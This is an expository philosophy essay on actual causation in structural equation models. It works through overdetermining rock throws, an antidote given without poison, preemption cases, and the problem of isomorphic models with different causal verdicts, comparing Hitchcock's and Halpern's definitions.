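# Causal models with the same structure that draw different causal judgments

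## Causal models, actual causes and the argument from identical structure

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it caused, as in "the lightning strike caused the forest fire" or "the faulty brakes caused the accident". General causation relates kinds of events, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". Philosophers have long sought a definition of actual causation, and lawyers need a working one whenever a court has to decide whose act did the damage. Since about 2000, much of the search for a definition, in both philosophy and computer science, has used causal models. A causal model lists some variables, gives each dependent variable an equation that fixes its value from the values of others, and records the values that the variables actually took. Researchers hope to work out what caused what from a clear enough description of what depends on what.

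Some pairs of situations fit exactly the same causal model, yet people call an event a cause in one and deny that the corresponding event is a cause in the other. No rule that identifies causes from the model alone can agree with both judgments. Some philosophers conclude that the models lack a variable. Others conclude that a model must also record which values are defaults, meaning the values that things normally have, or have when nothing acts on them. An example model helps show why the difficulty is more than a defect in a particular definition.

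### Two rocks and one equation

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. The rocks hit it at the same moment and the window shatters, though either rock alone would have been enough. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination, where two events are each sufficient for an outcome and are equally good candidates for its cause.

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, represents the episode with three variables. X is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not; Y does the same for Billy; Z is 1 if the window shatters and 0 if it stays whole. Nothing else in the model determines X or Y, so the model simply records their values, X = 1 and Y = 1. Z has an equation:

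Z = max(X, Y)

Z takes the larger of the two values, so the window shatters if at least one child throws. Here Z = max(1, 1) = 1.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) explain in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that the equals sign is closer to an assignment in a programming language than to the equals sign of algebra. Values pass only from the right-hand side to the left. The equation covers four possibilities. The window shatters if only Suzy throws, only Billy throws or both throw, and it stays whole if neither does. Three of these are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise.

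To evaluate a counterfactual, one intervenes on the model by replacing the equation of the variable in question with a fixed value, leaving every other equation alone, and solving again. If Suzy had not thrown, X would be 0, Y would still be 1, and Z would be max(0, 1) = 1, so the window would still shatter. If a steel shutter had dropped and kept the window whole, Z = 0 would replace Z's equation, and X and Y would remain at 1. Without this rule, one would infer from an unbroken window that the children never threw, and causes would seem to depend on their effects. The models used here also contain no loops (no variable depends on itself, even through others), so the equations always have exactly one solution.

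Real rocks sometimes miss, but the equation leaves this out because it describes only these throws, with the aim and force they had.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation by means of a causal model is not circular, because the causal information already in the model is of a different kind. The equations encode what would happen under interventions, and Z = max(X, Y) does not settle whether Suzy's throw caused the shattering. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, adds that the equations are enough for predicting what will happen and for choosing an intervention. People make judgments of actual causation afterwards, when they ask which of several acts was responsible for the outcome. Authors disagree about whether the counterfactuals are basic or rest on underlying mechanisms, but the tests below work the same way on either view.

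McDonald calls a model accurate when the values it records are right and all the counterfactuals it implies are true. The values of each variable must also be mutually exclusive and together cover the alternatives, and different variables must stand for distinct events. "Suzy throws" and "Suzy throws hard" could not be two variables, because the second logically cannot happen without the first. The rock model meets all these conditions.

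### What plain dependence misses

The lawyer's "but for" test is whether the window would have broken without the throw. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and modern work on it begins with David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation". If only X or only Y is set to 0, Z stays at 1. Z falls to 0 only if both are set to 0. So the shattering depends on neither throw, although nothing except the rocks broke the window.

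On Lewis's 1973 theory, c is a cause of e if a chain of dependences connects them, even if e does not itself depend on c. For example, e may depend on d, and d on c. There is no such chain from X to Z here, even if we add a variable F between them for Suzy's rock in mid-flight, so that F = X and Z = max(F, Y). F depends on X, but Z does not depend on F, because Billy's rock is also in the air.

The majority view is that each throw is a cause, and several definitions were shaped to fit it, but philosophers differ on how clear the intuition is. Hitchcock (2007) reports that most people, though not all, have this intuition about two poisoners who dose the same cup, a case with the same equation. Lewis said he had no clear intuition about such cases and dismissed them as useless for deciding between theories. McDonald grants that intuitions are less vivid here than elsewhere but finds it natural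 to count both throws. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, treats "each is a cause" as the intuitive verdict. All of these are philosophers' reports of their own reactions and those of their colleagues, not survey results.

### Three tests

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, proposed using routes between variables to judge causation. A route from one variable to another is a chain in which each variable appears in the equation for the next. Under the strict route test, C caused E if changing C changes E when some variables off a route from C to E are held at their actual values.

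A small change to the story shows why it helps to hold Y fixed. Billy now stands by with a rock and throws only if Suzy does not, so Y = 1 − X. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the window shatters. If she had not thrown, Billy would have, and the window would have shattered anyway, so her throw does not count as a cause under a test of plain dependence. But if we hold Y at its actual value of 0 and set X to 0, then Z = max(0, 0) = 0. Given that Billy did not throw, the window would have survived without Suzy's rock, which is a good reason to say that her rock broke it. Holding Y fixed removes the influence that Suzy's throw has through Billy and leaves only its direct influence. Hitchcock's own version has a trainee assassin and a supervisor with a second gun.

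When Suzy and Billy throw simultaneously, the only route from X to Z is direct, and the only variable off that route is Y, whose actual value is 1. If we hold Y at 1 and set X to 0, Z is still 1, so Suzy's throw fails the strict route test. Billy's throw fails by the same calculation. Hitchcock admits this and observes that Lewis's theory has the same problem.

The wide route test relaxes the condition. Variables off the route may take values they did not actually have, provided that everything on the route keeps its actual value. For Suzy's throw, setting Y to 0 while X stays at 1 gives Z = max(1, 0) = 1, which is Z's actual value, so the change to Y is permitted. If X is then set to 0 while Y stays at 0, Z drops to 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same reasoning with the names exchanged shows that Billy's throw is a cause too.

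Suppose a thicker window breaks only if two rocks hit it, so Z = min(X, Y). Suzy throws and Billy doesn't, so X = 1, Y = 0 and Z = 0. Without the proviso, we could set Y to 1. Z would then depend on X, and Suzy's throw would count as a cause of the window staying whole. The proviso rules this out because setting Y to 1 while X is 1 breaks the window, which changes a value on the route.

The wide route test does not rule out enough. Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl described a prisoner whom either of two guns could kill. The first gun needs A to load it and B to fire it, while C loads and fires the second alone. A loads (A = 1), B does not fire (B = 0), C shoots (C = 1), and the prisoner dies (D = 1), where D = max(min(A, B), C). If B is set to 1 and C to 0, D is still 1, so the test permits both changes, and under them D depends on A. The test therefore counts loading a gun that nobody fired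 as a cause of the death. Hopkins and Pearl aimed the example at a definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, which also allows non-actual values. (*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) ranks this definition as the most influential of its kind, judging by citations.) Halpern and Pearl repaired it by requiring that the outcome stay the same under each part of the change as well as under the whole. If C is set to 0 and B is left at 0, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause. Hitchcock had already conceded in 2001 that the wide test was less intuitive and less well motivated than the strict one.

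Ten years after that repair Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went back to actual values only, and recovered the missing causes by another device: a cause may be a set of events. On the modified definition a set of events is a cause of E if

- every event in the set happened, and so did E;
- with some other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values, some change to the variables in the set makes E fail to happen;
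- no smaller set taken from it meets the two conditions above.

Suzy's throw alone does not meet the conditions, because setting X to 0 leaves Z at 1 whether or not Y is held at 1. Billy's throw alone fails for the same reason. Setting both X and Y to 0 makes Z 0. Since neither throw meets the conditions alone, the pair is the smallest set that does, and so it is the cause. Each throw is *part* of a cause, and Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often such parts. Requiring the smallest set excludes irrelevant events. Without this requirement, dropping a lit cigarette *and sneezing* would be a cause of the fire.

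Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified definition that it distinguishes the two windows. If both children throw at the thick window, each throw is a cause, because the glass would have held without either one. If both throw at the thin window, which either throw would break, only the pair of throws is a cause. Halpern also concedes that one might prefer the older definitions because they call each of two sufficient events a cause. The formalism cannot settle whether calling each throw "part of a cause" captures the majority intuition about the rocks or addresses a different question, because that depends on which everyday word one matches with which technical one.

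### Accurate but not yet apt

A test can give a different verdict when variables are added to the model, even though the story stays the same. Halpern shows this with a forest that burns after both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The same construction works for the window, where it adds three variables for how the glass breaks: A if Suzy's rock alone breaks it, B if Billy's rock alone does, and C if both do.

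A = min(X, 1 − Y)
B = min(1 − X, Y)
C = min(X, Y)
Z = max(A, B, C)

The actual values are A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. If we hold A and B at 0 and set X to 0, then C and Z both become 0. So under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is now a cause by itself, whereas before it was only part of one.

Halpern thinks this result is correct, because someone who includes the manner of breaking in the model cares about how the glass breaks. If B meant only "Billy throws and Suzy does not", then X = 0, Y = 1 and B = 0 would be a contradiction. The enlarged model is therefore legitimate only if B stands for a separate event in the glass. If it does, one episode has two accurate models with different verdicts, which one may find more troubling than Halpern does.

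A model must therefore be apt, which means that it is accurate and also suitable for identifying causes, but there is no agreed list of what suitability requires. In 2001 Hitchcock asked that a model imply no false counterfactuals, posit no dependence between events that are not distinct, and leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. The 2007 paper adds that a model must contain enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of the situation, but describes choosing an appropriate model as "more a matter of art than science".

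### Relabelling

Using 1 for a throw is an arbitrary choice, so the digits can be misleading. Let X′ be 1 if Suzy does *not* throw and 0 if she does, let Y′ do the same for Billy, and let Z′ be 1 if the window stays whole. The window stays whole only if neither child throws, so the equation becomes Z′ = min(X′, Y′), and all three actual values are 0.

| Who throws | X, Y → Z | X′, Y′ → Z′ |
|---|---|---|
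| Both (the actual case) | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Suzy only | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Billy only | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The right-hand column describes the same two rocks, though someone who saw only that column might think that nothing happened and that two conditions were jointly required for something to happen. The wide route test also gives the same result. If Y′ is set to 1, Z′ = min(0, 1) is still 0, and if X′ is then set to 1 as well, Z′ changes to 1. The tests use only which values are actual, which combinations give which results, and which variables appear in which equations. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout preserves all of this.

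Authors sometimes give the digits a meaning. In his 2007 paper, Hitchcock generally writes 0 for a variable's default value and 1 for a deviant value, one that departs from the default. The digits are informative there only because Hitchcock assigns defaults in addition to the variables and equations. Deleting that assignment would not change which counterfactuals are true.

Two models are isomorphic if relabelling their variables and values one to one makes them identical, including their actual values. Halpern's forest fire is isomorphic to the thin window when lightning or a match alone would have been enough to start the fire and both occurred. If L stands for the lightning, M for the match and FF for the fire, then FF = max(L, M) with L = M = 1, and the model differs from that of the window only in its names. This troubles no one, because people are likely to judge the lightning and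 the match the same way they judge the two rocks.

The clause about actual values rules out some models that would otherwise count as isomorphic. Suppose the wood is so wet that the fire needs both lightning and match, FF = min(L, M), and both occur. Relabelling can turn this min into a max, as it turned a max into a min above, but the actual values then become 0, 0 and 0, whereas the rock model of the thin window has 1, 1 and 1. No other relabelling makes the models match, because exactly one of the four input combinations produces the actual outcome in the wet forest, while three do at the thin window. The two models are therefore not isomorphic, even though they have the same diagram of arrows.

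### The argument

Take two situations, each with a candidate cause and an effect, and suppose the following.

1. Both situations have accurate models, and the models are isomorphic, with the candidate cause and the effect in one matched to those in the other.
2. A test that uses only the model gives both candidate causes the same verdict.
3. People judge that the candidate in one situation was a cause and that the candidate in the other was not.
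4. Therefore the test contradicts people's judgment in at least one of the two situations.

The argument applies to any test that uses only the causal model, however the test works. The pair that made the argument famous consists of Billy's throw and a bodyguard's antidote in coffee that turns out to contain no poison. The strict test, the wide test and the modified definition each give the same verdict on both.

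Eric Hiddleston published the antidote case in 2005 as a counterexample to particular definitions. McDonald credits Ned Hall and Hitchcock, both writing in 2007, with discovering the general problem, now usually called the problem of structural isomorphs. Halpern and Hitchcock later stated the problem for every definition of causation that appeals to counterfactuals. They also noticed that it can arise within a single story, when two events occupy matching places in one model and people blame only one of them.

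The first premise can be checked in each case by writing out the equations, and the second is close to a truth of logic. The third rests on judgments about cases, which are often less clear than a yes or a no. Hitchcock, who declines to say which intuitions are correct, claims only that people are more strongly inclined to deny causation for the antidote than for one of two simultaneous poisonings. If the judgments differ only in strength, a test that gives both cases the same verdict might not directly contradict anyone's judgment. But it would still leave the difference in strength unexplained, and the tests were meant in large part to explain people's causal judgments.

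One can resist the argument by rejecting one of the judgments. Perhaps people are wrong about one of the two situations, and the events stand in the same causal relation in both. Lewis's indifference to overdetermination points towards this response. But a theory that may overrule intuitions whenever they are inconvenient loses most of the evidence in its favour. McDonald finds no one in the literature on structural isomorphs who responds this way.

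Another response is to reject one of the models. Both are accurate, but one may not be apt, because it omits something that matters to what caused what. Adding the missing variable may remove the isomorphism, and with it the first step in the inference from model to mistaken verdict. This response keeps causation a matter of structure, with no reference to anyone's norms or expectations. The danger is that one adds variables until the model gives the desired verdict and then declares that model apt. McDonald aims to prevent this with a rule, stated in advance, about which variables a model must contain.

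The remaining option is to leave the models as they are and add information that the equations do not contain. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be "more to causality than just the structural equations", and combined the theory of causation with a theory of defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole possibilities by how normal they are. Situations with the same equations can then have different rankings, and people who agree about every counterfactual can still disagree about the cause. McDonald objects that there are many competing kinds of norm, and that if social conventions help to determine what causes what, causation is no longer independent of human minds. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that several kinds of norm are relevant, so the objection is more a description of their proposal's drawbacks than a refutation of it.

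These responses can be combined, and a single one need not fit every pair. A missing variable may be the obvious explanation in one case and look contrived in another. It is not settled whether structure is enough or added information is needed. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven definitions of actual causation between 2020 and 2025, and Beckers has traced a shift in their position. Three of the earlier definitions separate a railway-switch case from a case of an unneeded backup by structure alone, while the latest three rely on a condition about deviant values. Beckers argues that their later definitions give the wrong result on some version of these cases whichever of the two positions they keep.

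## An antidote without poison and two rocks at one window

An assassin intends to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind at the last minute. The king's bodyguard compulsively puts antidote in the coffee every morning and has already done so today. The antidote is harmless by itself and would have neutralised any poison. The king drinks the coffee and survives. Philosophers call this case bogus prevention. It seems wrong to say that the antidote caused him to survive, since, as Hitchcock remarks, he was "never at risk in the first place".

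In *Causal powers* (2005), Hiddleston used the case against the definitions of Hitchcock and of Halpern and Pearl. The alternative Hiddleston proposed starts from Nancy Cartwright's idea that things have causal powers, which Patricia Cheng had defended as a psychological theory of learning. Hiddleston's theory distinguishes powers to generate an effect from powers to prevent one. This suggests a simple explanation of the coffee case. An antidote has the power to stop poison from killing, but a clean cup contains no poison for it to act on. The equations of a causal model do not distinguish the two kinds of power.

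Hall discussed the same kind of case under the name "non-existent threats". In McDonald's version, a neighbourhood patrol guards a house while a family sleeps. If a burglar comes and the patrol stops him, the patrol causes the family to sleep peacefully. If no burglar comes, the patrol is a mere safeguard, and the family would have slept as well without it. Hall argued that analyses built on structural equations would count the patrol as a cause of the family's peaceful sleep on both nights, and offered a different theory. *Structural Equations and Causation* (Hitchcock 2009) replied to the critique and gave six counterexamples to Hall's theory.

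### One model for the coffee and the window

Hitchcock models the coffee with A = 1 if the assassin poisons it, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds antidote and D = 1 if the victim dies. Death requires poison and no antidote, so D = min(A, 1 − B), and the actual values are A = 0, B = 1 and D = 0. This looks nothing like the rocks until one changes the labels. McDonald lets X be 1 if the assassin does *not* poison the coffee, Y be 1 if the bodyguard adds antidote, and Z be 1 if the king survives. Then X = 1 − A, Y = B and Z = 1 − D, which gives

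Z = 1 − min(1 − X, 1 − Y) = max(X, Y)

with X = 1, Y = 1 and Z = 1. These are the equation and the values for Suzy and Billy.

| X, Y → Z | The coffee | The window |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 → 1 (actual) | No poison, antidote: the king lives | Both throw: it shatters |
| 1, 0 → 1 | No poison, no antidote: the king lives | Suzy alone throws: it shatters |
| 0, 1 → 1 | Poison, antidote: the king lives | Billy alone throws: it shatters |
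| 0, 0 → 0 | Poison, no antidote: the king dies | Neither throws: it stays whole |

Every row is true of both stories, so the model is accurate for both. The bodyguard adds antidote compulsively, whether or not there is a plot, so X and Y are independent, just as the two throws are. If the bodyguard added it only on learning of a plot, Y would depend on X, and the coffee story would need a different model. The antidote corresponds to Billy's throw, and the assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's.

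Under the strict route test, we hold X at 1, because X is off the only route from Y to Z, which is direct. Setting Y to 0 then gives Z = max(1, 0) = 1. The king lives without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause of his survival. This is the right answer for the bodyguard, but the same calculation wrongly implies that Billy's throw was not a cause of the shattering.

The wide route test lets us set X to 0, because with Y at 1 the king survives anyway and nothing on the route changes. In the story, this means supposing a poisoning that never took place. With X at 0, the king dies if Y is set to 0, so the test counts the bodyguard's antidote as a cause of his survival, for the same reason that it counts Billy's throw as a cause of the shattering.

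Halpern's modified definition does not allow setting X to 0 in a test of Y alone, so Y alone does not qualify as a cause. Neither does X alone. Changing both to 0 makes Z = 0, so the smallest set that qualifies is the pair, and the cause of the king's survival is the assassin's restraint together with the antidote. The antidote is therefore part of a cause, as each throw was in the window example.

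Anyone who wants to count Billy and discount the bodyguard therefore gains nothing by switching tests.

### Adding the neutralisation

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, answered that the model of the coffee is too impoverished to use. As McDonald presents their argument, the model lacks a variable for whether the antidote neutralises the poison. Brad Weslake had already credited a variable of this kind to Hitchcock, and Halpern and Hitchcock had noticed that including it produces the desired verdict.

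Let N be 1 if neutralisation of poison takes place in the coffee and 0 if it does not. Neutralisation needs both poison and antidote, and the king survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it:

N = min(1 − X, Y)
Z = max(X, N)

With X and Y both at 1, N = min(0, 1) = 0 and Z = max(1, 0) = 1. When X is 1, N is 0 and the king lives, whatever the bodyguard does. When X is 0 and Y is 1, N is 1 and he lives. When both are 0, N is 0 and he dies. These outcomes match the table above, and every counterfactual about the three original variables keeps its truth value. But the antidote can now affect the king's survival only through N, which is actually 0.

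X is the only variable off the route from Y through N to Z. Holding X at 1 and setting Y to 0 leaves N at 0 and Z at 1, so the antidote still fails the strict test.

The new variable, N, changes the result of the wide test. To make the king's life depend on the antidote, we have to set X to 0. But with the antidote in the cup, it would neutralise the poison, and N would change from 0 to 1. N is on the route, so the test does not allow this change. If X stays at 1, the king lives whatever the bodyguard does. No permitted setting makes Z depend on Y, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

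The modified definition also rules out the antidote as a cause, by a different calculation. Changing X and Y together still kills the king, but the pair is no longer the smallest set that does so. If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and change only X, Z = max(0, 0) = 0, so X meets the conditions alone. The antidote doesn't belong to any other smallest set either, because Z stays at 1 as long as X does, whatever the values of Y and N.

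| Test | Antidote, without N | Antidote, with N | Restraint, without N | Restraint, with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dependence | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Strict route test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Wide route test | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Modified definition | Part of a cause | Not part of any cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

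Blanchard and Schaffer, who use the wide test, wanted this result. The coffee model needs N and the rocks model can keep its three variables, so the two are no longer isomorphic. McDonald's rule also requires N.

### Did the assassin's restraint save the king?

The right-hand column of the table shows the drawback. The restraint was already a cause under the wide test. Now it is also a cause under the strict test, and under the modified definition it has gone from being part of a cause to being a cause by itself.

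"The king is alive because the assassin lost her nerve" sounds natural until one hears about the antidote. It then sounds doubtful, because he would have lived anyway. The tests still count her loss of nerve as a cause because they hold N at 0. This means supposing that the antidote, though present, does not neutralise the poison, so the king would have died if the assassin had poisoned the coffee. The strict test relied on the same kind of supposition when it kept the standby Billy from throwing, and few people object to that, though one may object here that the antidote was perfectly good and would not have failed.

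The objection is stronger because McDonald uses exactly these equations and values for a case in which Suzy's rock reaches the window before Billy's, with N standing for Billy's rock hitting the window. Suzy's throw takes the place of the assassin's restraint, and it is plainly a cause of the shattering. So anyone who denies that the restraint caused the king to survive has a new pair of isomorphic models with different verdicts, and N is already in both of them. Adding N therefore solves the problem for the bodyguard only if its defenders accept that the assassin's restraint caused the king to survive.

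They may be content with that verdict, depending on what they think about omissions. The assassin did nothing to the coffee, and the king simply remained alive. Wolff (2010), writing on the psychology of causation, defines causation by omission as causation in which the absence of an influence brings about an effect. Theories that identify causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity have particular trouble with it, since an absence has nothing to transfer. Among philosophers, Hitchcock counts Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer as accepting omissions as genuine causes and Helen Beebee as rejecting them, while Phil Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this sort of division "the problem of disagreement" and doubt that any single theory can respect all the judgments without contradiction.

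McDonald treats an omission, such as Suzy's not throwing, as an event with a negative property, so the restraint is at least the kind of thing that can be a cause. Someone who thinks omissions never cause anything can deny that the restraint is a cause. But the equations do not show which values are omissions, so this person needs information from outside the model, and adding N was meant to avoid that need.

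### Hitchcock's treatment

Hitchcock's own 2007 solution gives a different answer about the assassin. It keeps the three-variable model and marks each variable's default value: no poison, no antidote, the victim alive. Hitchcock tests a candidate cause by looking at the network made up of the candidate, the effect and every variable on the routes between them, with all other variables held at their actual values. He calls this network self-contained if each variable that others in the network feed into takes its default value whenever those others take theirs. In a self-contained network, the candidate is a cause if and only if the effect depends on it.

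In the bodyguard case, the network consists of the antidote and the victim's fate. There is no poison in the cup, so the victim lives if the bodyguard gives no antidote. A default therefore leads to a default, which makes the network self-contained. The victim's survival does not depend on the antidote, so under Hitchcock's rule the antidote was not a cause.

The case is different when two poisoners dose the same cup. If the first does nothing, which is the default, the second's poison still kills the victim, which is a departure from the default. The network is therefore not self-contained, and under the rule, the verdict depends on a more permissive test such as the wide one, which counts both poisoners as causes. The same holds for the two rocks if we take an unbroken window as the default.

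On this rule, the assassin's restraint also did not cause the victim to survive. Restraint and survival are both defaults, and with antidote in the cup, survival does not depend on the restraint. Neither person's conduct therefore counts as a cause of survival, which fits better with the thought that there was never any danger. Adding N, with no neutralisation as its default, would not change this.

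The two solutions disagree about the assassin, and a reader's view of her restraint is some evidence for preferring one over the other. Hitchcock's answer depends on the choice of defaults, and *Conjoined cases* (2023) argues that one can join isomorphic cases into a single case that labels of normality cannot resolve.

### Is neutralisation a separate event?

The arithmetic works for any variable that fits the equation for N, whatever it stands for. This is a reason for caution, because the same construction works for the rocks. Let N be 1 if Billy's rock breaks the window by itself. N is then 0 when both children throw and 1 when only Billy throws. So N = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, N), which give the right outcome in all four cases. Billy's throw now fails all three tests and Suzy's passes all three, although the two children did the same thing. If the names were exchanged, Billy would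 be the sole cause.

McDonald's requirement that different variables stand for distinct events rules this out. "Billy's rock breaks the window by itself" logically includes the window's breaking, so N is not distinct from Z. If N instead meant only that Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, it would not be distinct from X and Y. N might stand for a real event in the glass, such as a pattern of cracks that only a single impact leaves, but then there is a corresponding event for Suzy's rock and another for the two rocks together. A model that includes all three events gives the two throws the same role.

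The case for treating neutralisation in the coffee as distinct is much stronger. It is a chemical reaction that takes time, and antidote and poison could lie in the same cup without reacting. The verdict about the assassin requires this possibility, because we reach it by holding N at 0 while supposing that both substances are present. The combination N = 1 with X = 1 is more awkward, because neutralisation then happens although the assassin never poisoned the cup. This makes sense only if poison got in some other way, but none of the verdicts above relies on this combination.

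The patrol is less straightforward. McDonald proposes that any model representing a threat and a safeguard may also include a variable for whether the prevention, whatever it is, occurs. If the variable represents the patrol turning a burglar back at the gate, it represents an ordinary event that does not happen on a night without burglars. The patrol then does not count as a cause, just as the bodyguard did not. But if the variable represents only that the patrol *prevented* a burglary, the model already contains a causal verdict of the kind it was supposed to help derive. Each use of such a variable therefore needs a physical description of the interaction.

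Hall's neuron version removes the physical description. Philosophers often draw causal stories as small networks of neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent, with connections that stimulate or inhibit. Here A stimulates E, and D would inhibit E if it fired. B would stimulate D, and C inhibits D. The equations, in which a product is 1 only if both factors are 1, are

D = B(1 − C)
E = A(1 − D)

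A and C fire and B does not, so D = 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 and E = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. C is like the patrol, B is like a burglar who never sets out, and D is like the break-in. C would block a signal from B, but B never sends one, and it seems wrong to call C's firing a cause of E's firing. Yet when A = 1, the two equations combine to give E = 1 − B(1 − C) = max(1 − B, C). This is the rock equation, with B's silence in place of Suzy's throw and C's firing in place of Billy's.

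The wide test counts C as a cause. If B fires, C still keeps D silent and E still fires, so the route from C through D to E is unchanged. If C then stops firing, D fires and E goes silent. The modified definition counts C's firing as part of a cause, together with B's silence. The strict test rejects C, as it rejected the antidote.

Every neuron in the picture already has a variable. D even lies between C and E, so a missing intermediate step is not the trouble. To get rid of C, we have to add a variable for the blocking of B's signal by C's:

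N = BC
D = B(1 − N)

N is actually 0. If B fired, N would change to 1, and N now lies on C's only route to E, so the wide test now rules out the supposition that made C a cause. C still fails the strict test. Under the modified definition, B's silence becomes a cause by itself, because if we hold N at 0 and make B fire, D fires and E does not. C is no longer part of any cause.

This last calculation supposes that B and C fire but the blocking does not happen. In the coffee case, that meant the reaction failed to start, but in the diagram it is hard to say what it could mean. If "blocking" is just another description of B and C firing together, the supposition is a contradiction and N breaks the rule about distinct events. N would stand for something real if we added a junction where C's signal meets B's and cancels it, but Hall's example specifies only which neurons fire and what follows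 when they do.

A defender of N can reply that any actual inhibition works through some such event, and that people tacitly imagine one when they look at the diagram. This is possible, but if someone judges C to be idle after being told that nothing intervenes between its signal and D's silence, the judgment must come from something other than a missing variable. Defaults could explain it, and the diagram may supply them. Hitchcock points out that, under the usual conventions for such diagrams, a neuron can fire only if another neuron stimulates it. A reader who knows these conventions takes silence as the resting state, but the equations do not include that information. Defaults seem to me the better explanation for this version of the case, though N remains a serious rival in the coffee case.

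### How much depends on Billy

The pair is a problem only if Billy's throw and the bodyguard's antidote deserve different verdicts. Lewis and McDonald hesitate over cases like Billy's, which suggests that the verdict on him is the less certain of the two. If neither throw is a cause by itself, the strict test gets both situations right without N or defaults. It also gets Hall's two nights right, since the family's sleep depends on the patrol only when a burglar comes.

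Giving up the verdict that Billy's throw was a cause is also a problem, because then two rocks break a window and neither throw caused it to break. Calling each throw part of a cause, rather than a cause, does not solve this. The modified definition makes precise the claim that the two throws jointly caused the window to break, but in the three-variable model of the coffee it also implies that the restraint and the antidote jointly caused the king to survive. Someone who thinks the antidote did nothing is unlikely to accept that it was part of the cause.

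Hitchcock, prompted by a referee, also considers a case without rocks, in which the coffee really does contain poison and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise it. With the poison taken as given, the victim survives if at least one of them acts, so the equation is again Z = max(X, Y), with both variables at 1. A person with no opinion about Suzy and Billy may still feel that these bodyguards have a better claim to have saved someone than the bodyguard whose king was never in danger. Both stories involve an antidote and a survivor, and they differ in whether there was a threat.

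The neutralisation variable separates these two cases. In the poisoned cup, N is actually 1 and stays at 1 if we remove either antidote. Under the wide test we can therefore set one bodyguard's contribution aside, and survival then depends on the other's, so both count as causes. Hitchcock's rule does less well. Either antidote keeps the victim in the default state of being alive, so under the rule neither bodyguard's action was a cause. Hitchcock grants that this may seem counterintuitive, but thinks people are less inclined to see causation here than with two poisoners. Hitchcock also suspects that the example is not symmetric, because whichever antidote goes in first neutralises the poison and leaves nothing for the second to neutralise.

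## Two rocks that arrive together or one after the other

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the glass. Moments later, Billy's rock flies through the space where the window used to be. Philosophers call this late preemption. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis uses "overdetermination" only for symmetrical cases, such as two rocks landing together, and "preemption" for all the asymmetrical ones. The preemption is late because Billy's attempt is still under way when the window breaks. In the version where he stood by, ready to throw if Suzy didn't, her throw stopped his attempt before it began.

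When Suzy's rock lands first, there is general agreement that her throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, as Halpern reports in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). When the rocks land together, Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each throw is a cause by itself. Andreas and Günther also call each throw "arguably a cause" in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, and observe that nobody wants to say the shattering was uncaused. So Billy's throw seems to be a cause if his rock lands with Suzy's, but not if it lands slightly later.

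### The old model with the old labels

X, Y and Z again stand for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the shattering. The window still stays whole only if neither child throws, so Z = max(X, Y), and all three variables equal 1. McDonald points out that this model is accurate for late preemption with the same variable meanings. We had to reinterpret every variable to fit the coffee story to the model, but we don't have to here because no variable records when a rock arrives.

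The three tests therefore give the same results as before, and all three are wrong about late preemption. Under the strict test neither throw is a cause, under the wide test both are, and under the modified definition the pair is the cause.

No other test that uses only this model could do better, because exchanging X and Y leaves the equation and the actual values the same, so any test must treat the two throws alike. This symmetry makes the case harder to dismiss than the antidote case. Someone who, like Lewis, has no opinion about simultaneous rocks can decline to compare Billy with the bodyguard. But in late preemption the two matching events belong to a single episode, and people confidently judge that only one of them is a cause.

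### Whether Billy's rock hits

The standard remedy is to add variables for whether each rock hits the window. McDonald notes that the one for Suzy's rock is unnecessary, since her throw affects everything else in the model only through her rock's hitting, and X can do the work of both. Let N be 1 if Billy's rock hits the window and 0 if it does not. Her rock is ahead of his, so his hits only if he throws and she doesn't:

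N = min(1 − X, Y)
Z = max(X, N)

The actual values are X = 1, Y = 1, N = 0 and Z = 1. Holding N at 0 and setting X to 0 gives Z = max(0, 0) = 0. Billy's rock never hit the window, and with that held fixed, the window would not have broken without Suzy's throw. Her throw is now a cause under the strict test, as well as under the wide test and the modified definition.

Billy's throw plays the same role in these equations as the antidote, and it is not a cause under any of the three tests, for the same reasons. Even the wide test does not allow removing Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would then hit and N would change.

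N has the same meaning in both stories and distinguishes them by capturing the difference in timing that the first model left out, so it isn't there only to produce these verdicts. When the rocks arrive together, both hit, and Billy's would have hit whether or not Suzy threw, so the equation is N = Y and the actual value is 1. The wide test can then set X to 0 without changing N, and Billy's throw remains a cause. N is also distinct from Z, since a rock can hit a window without breaking it.

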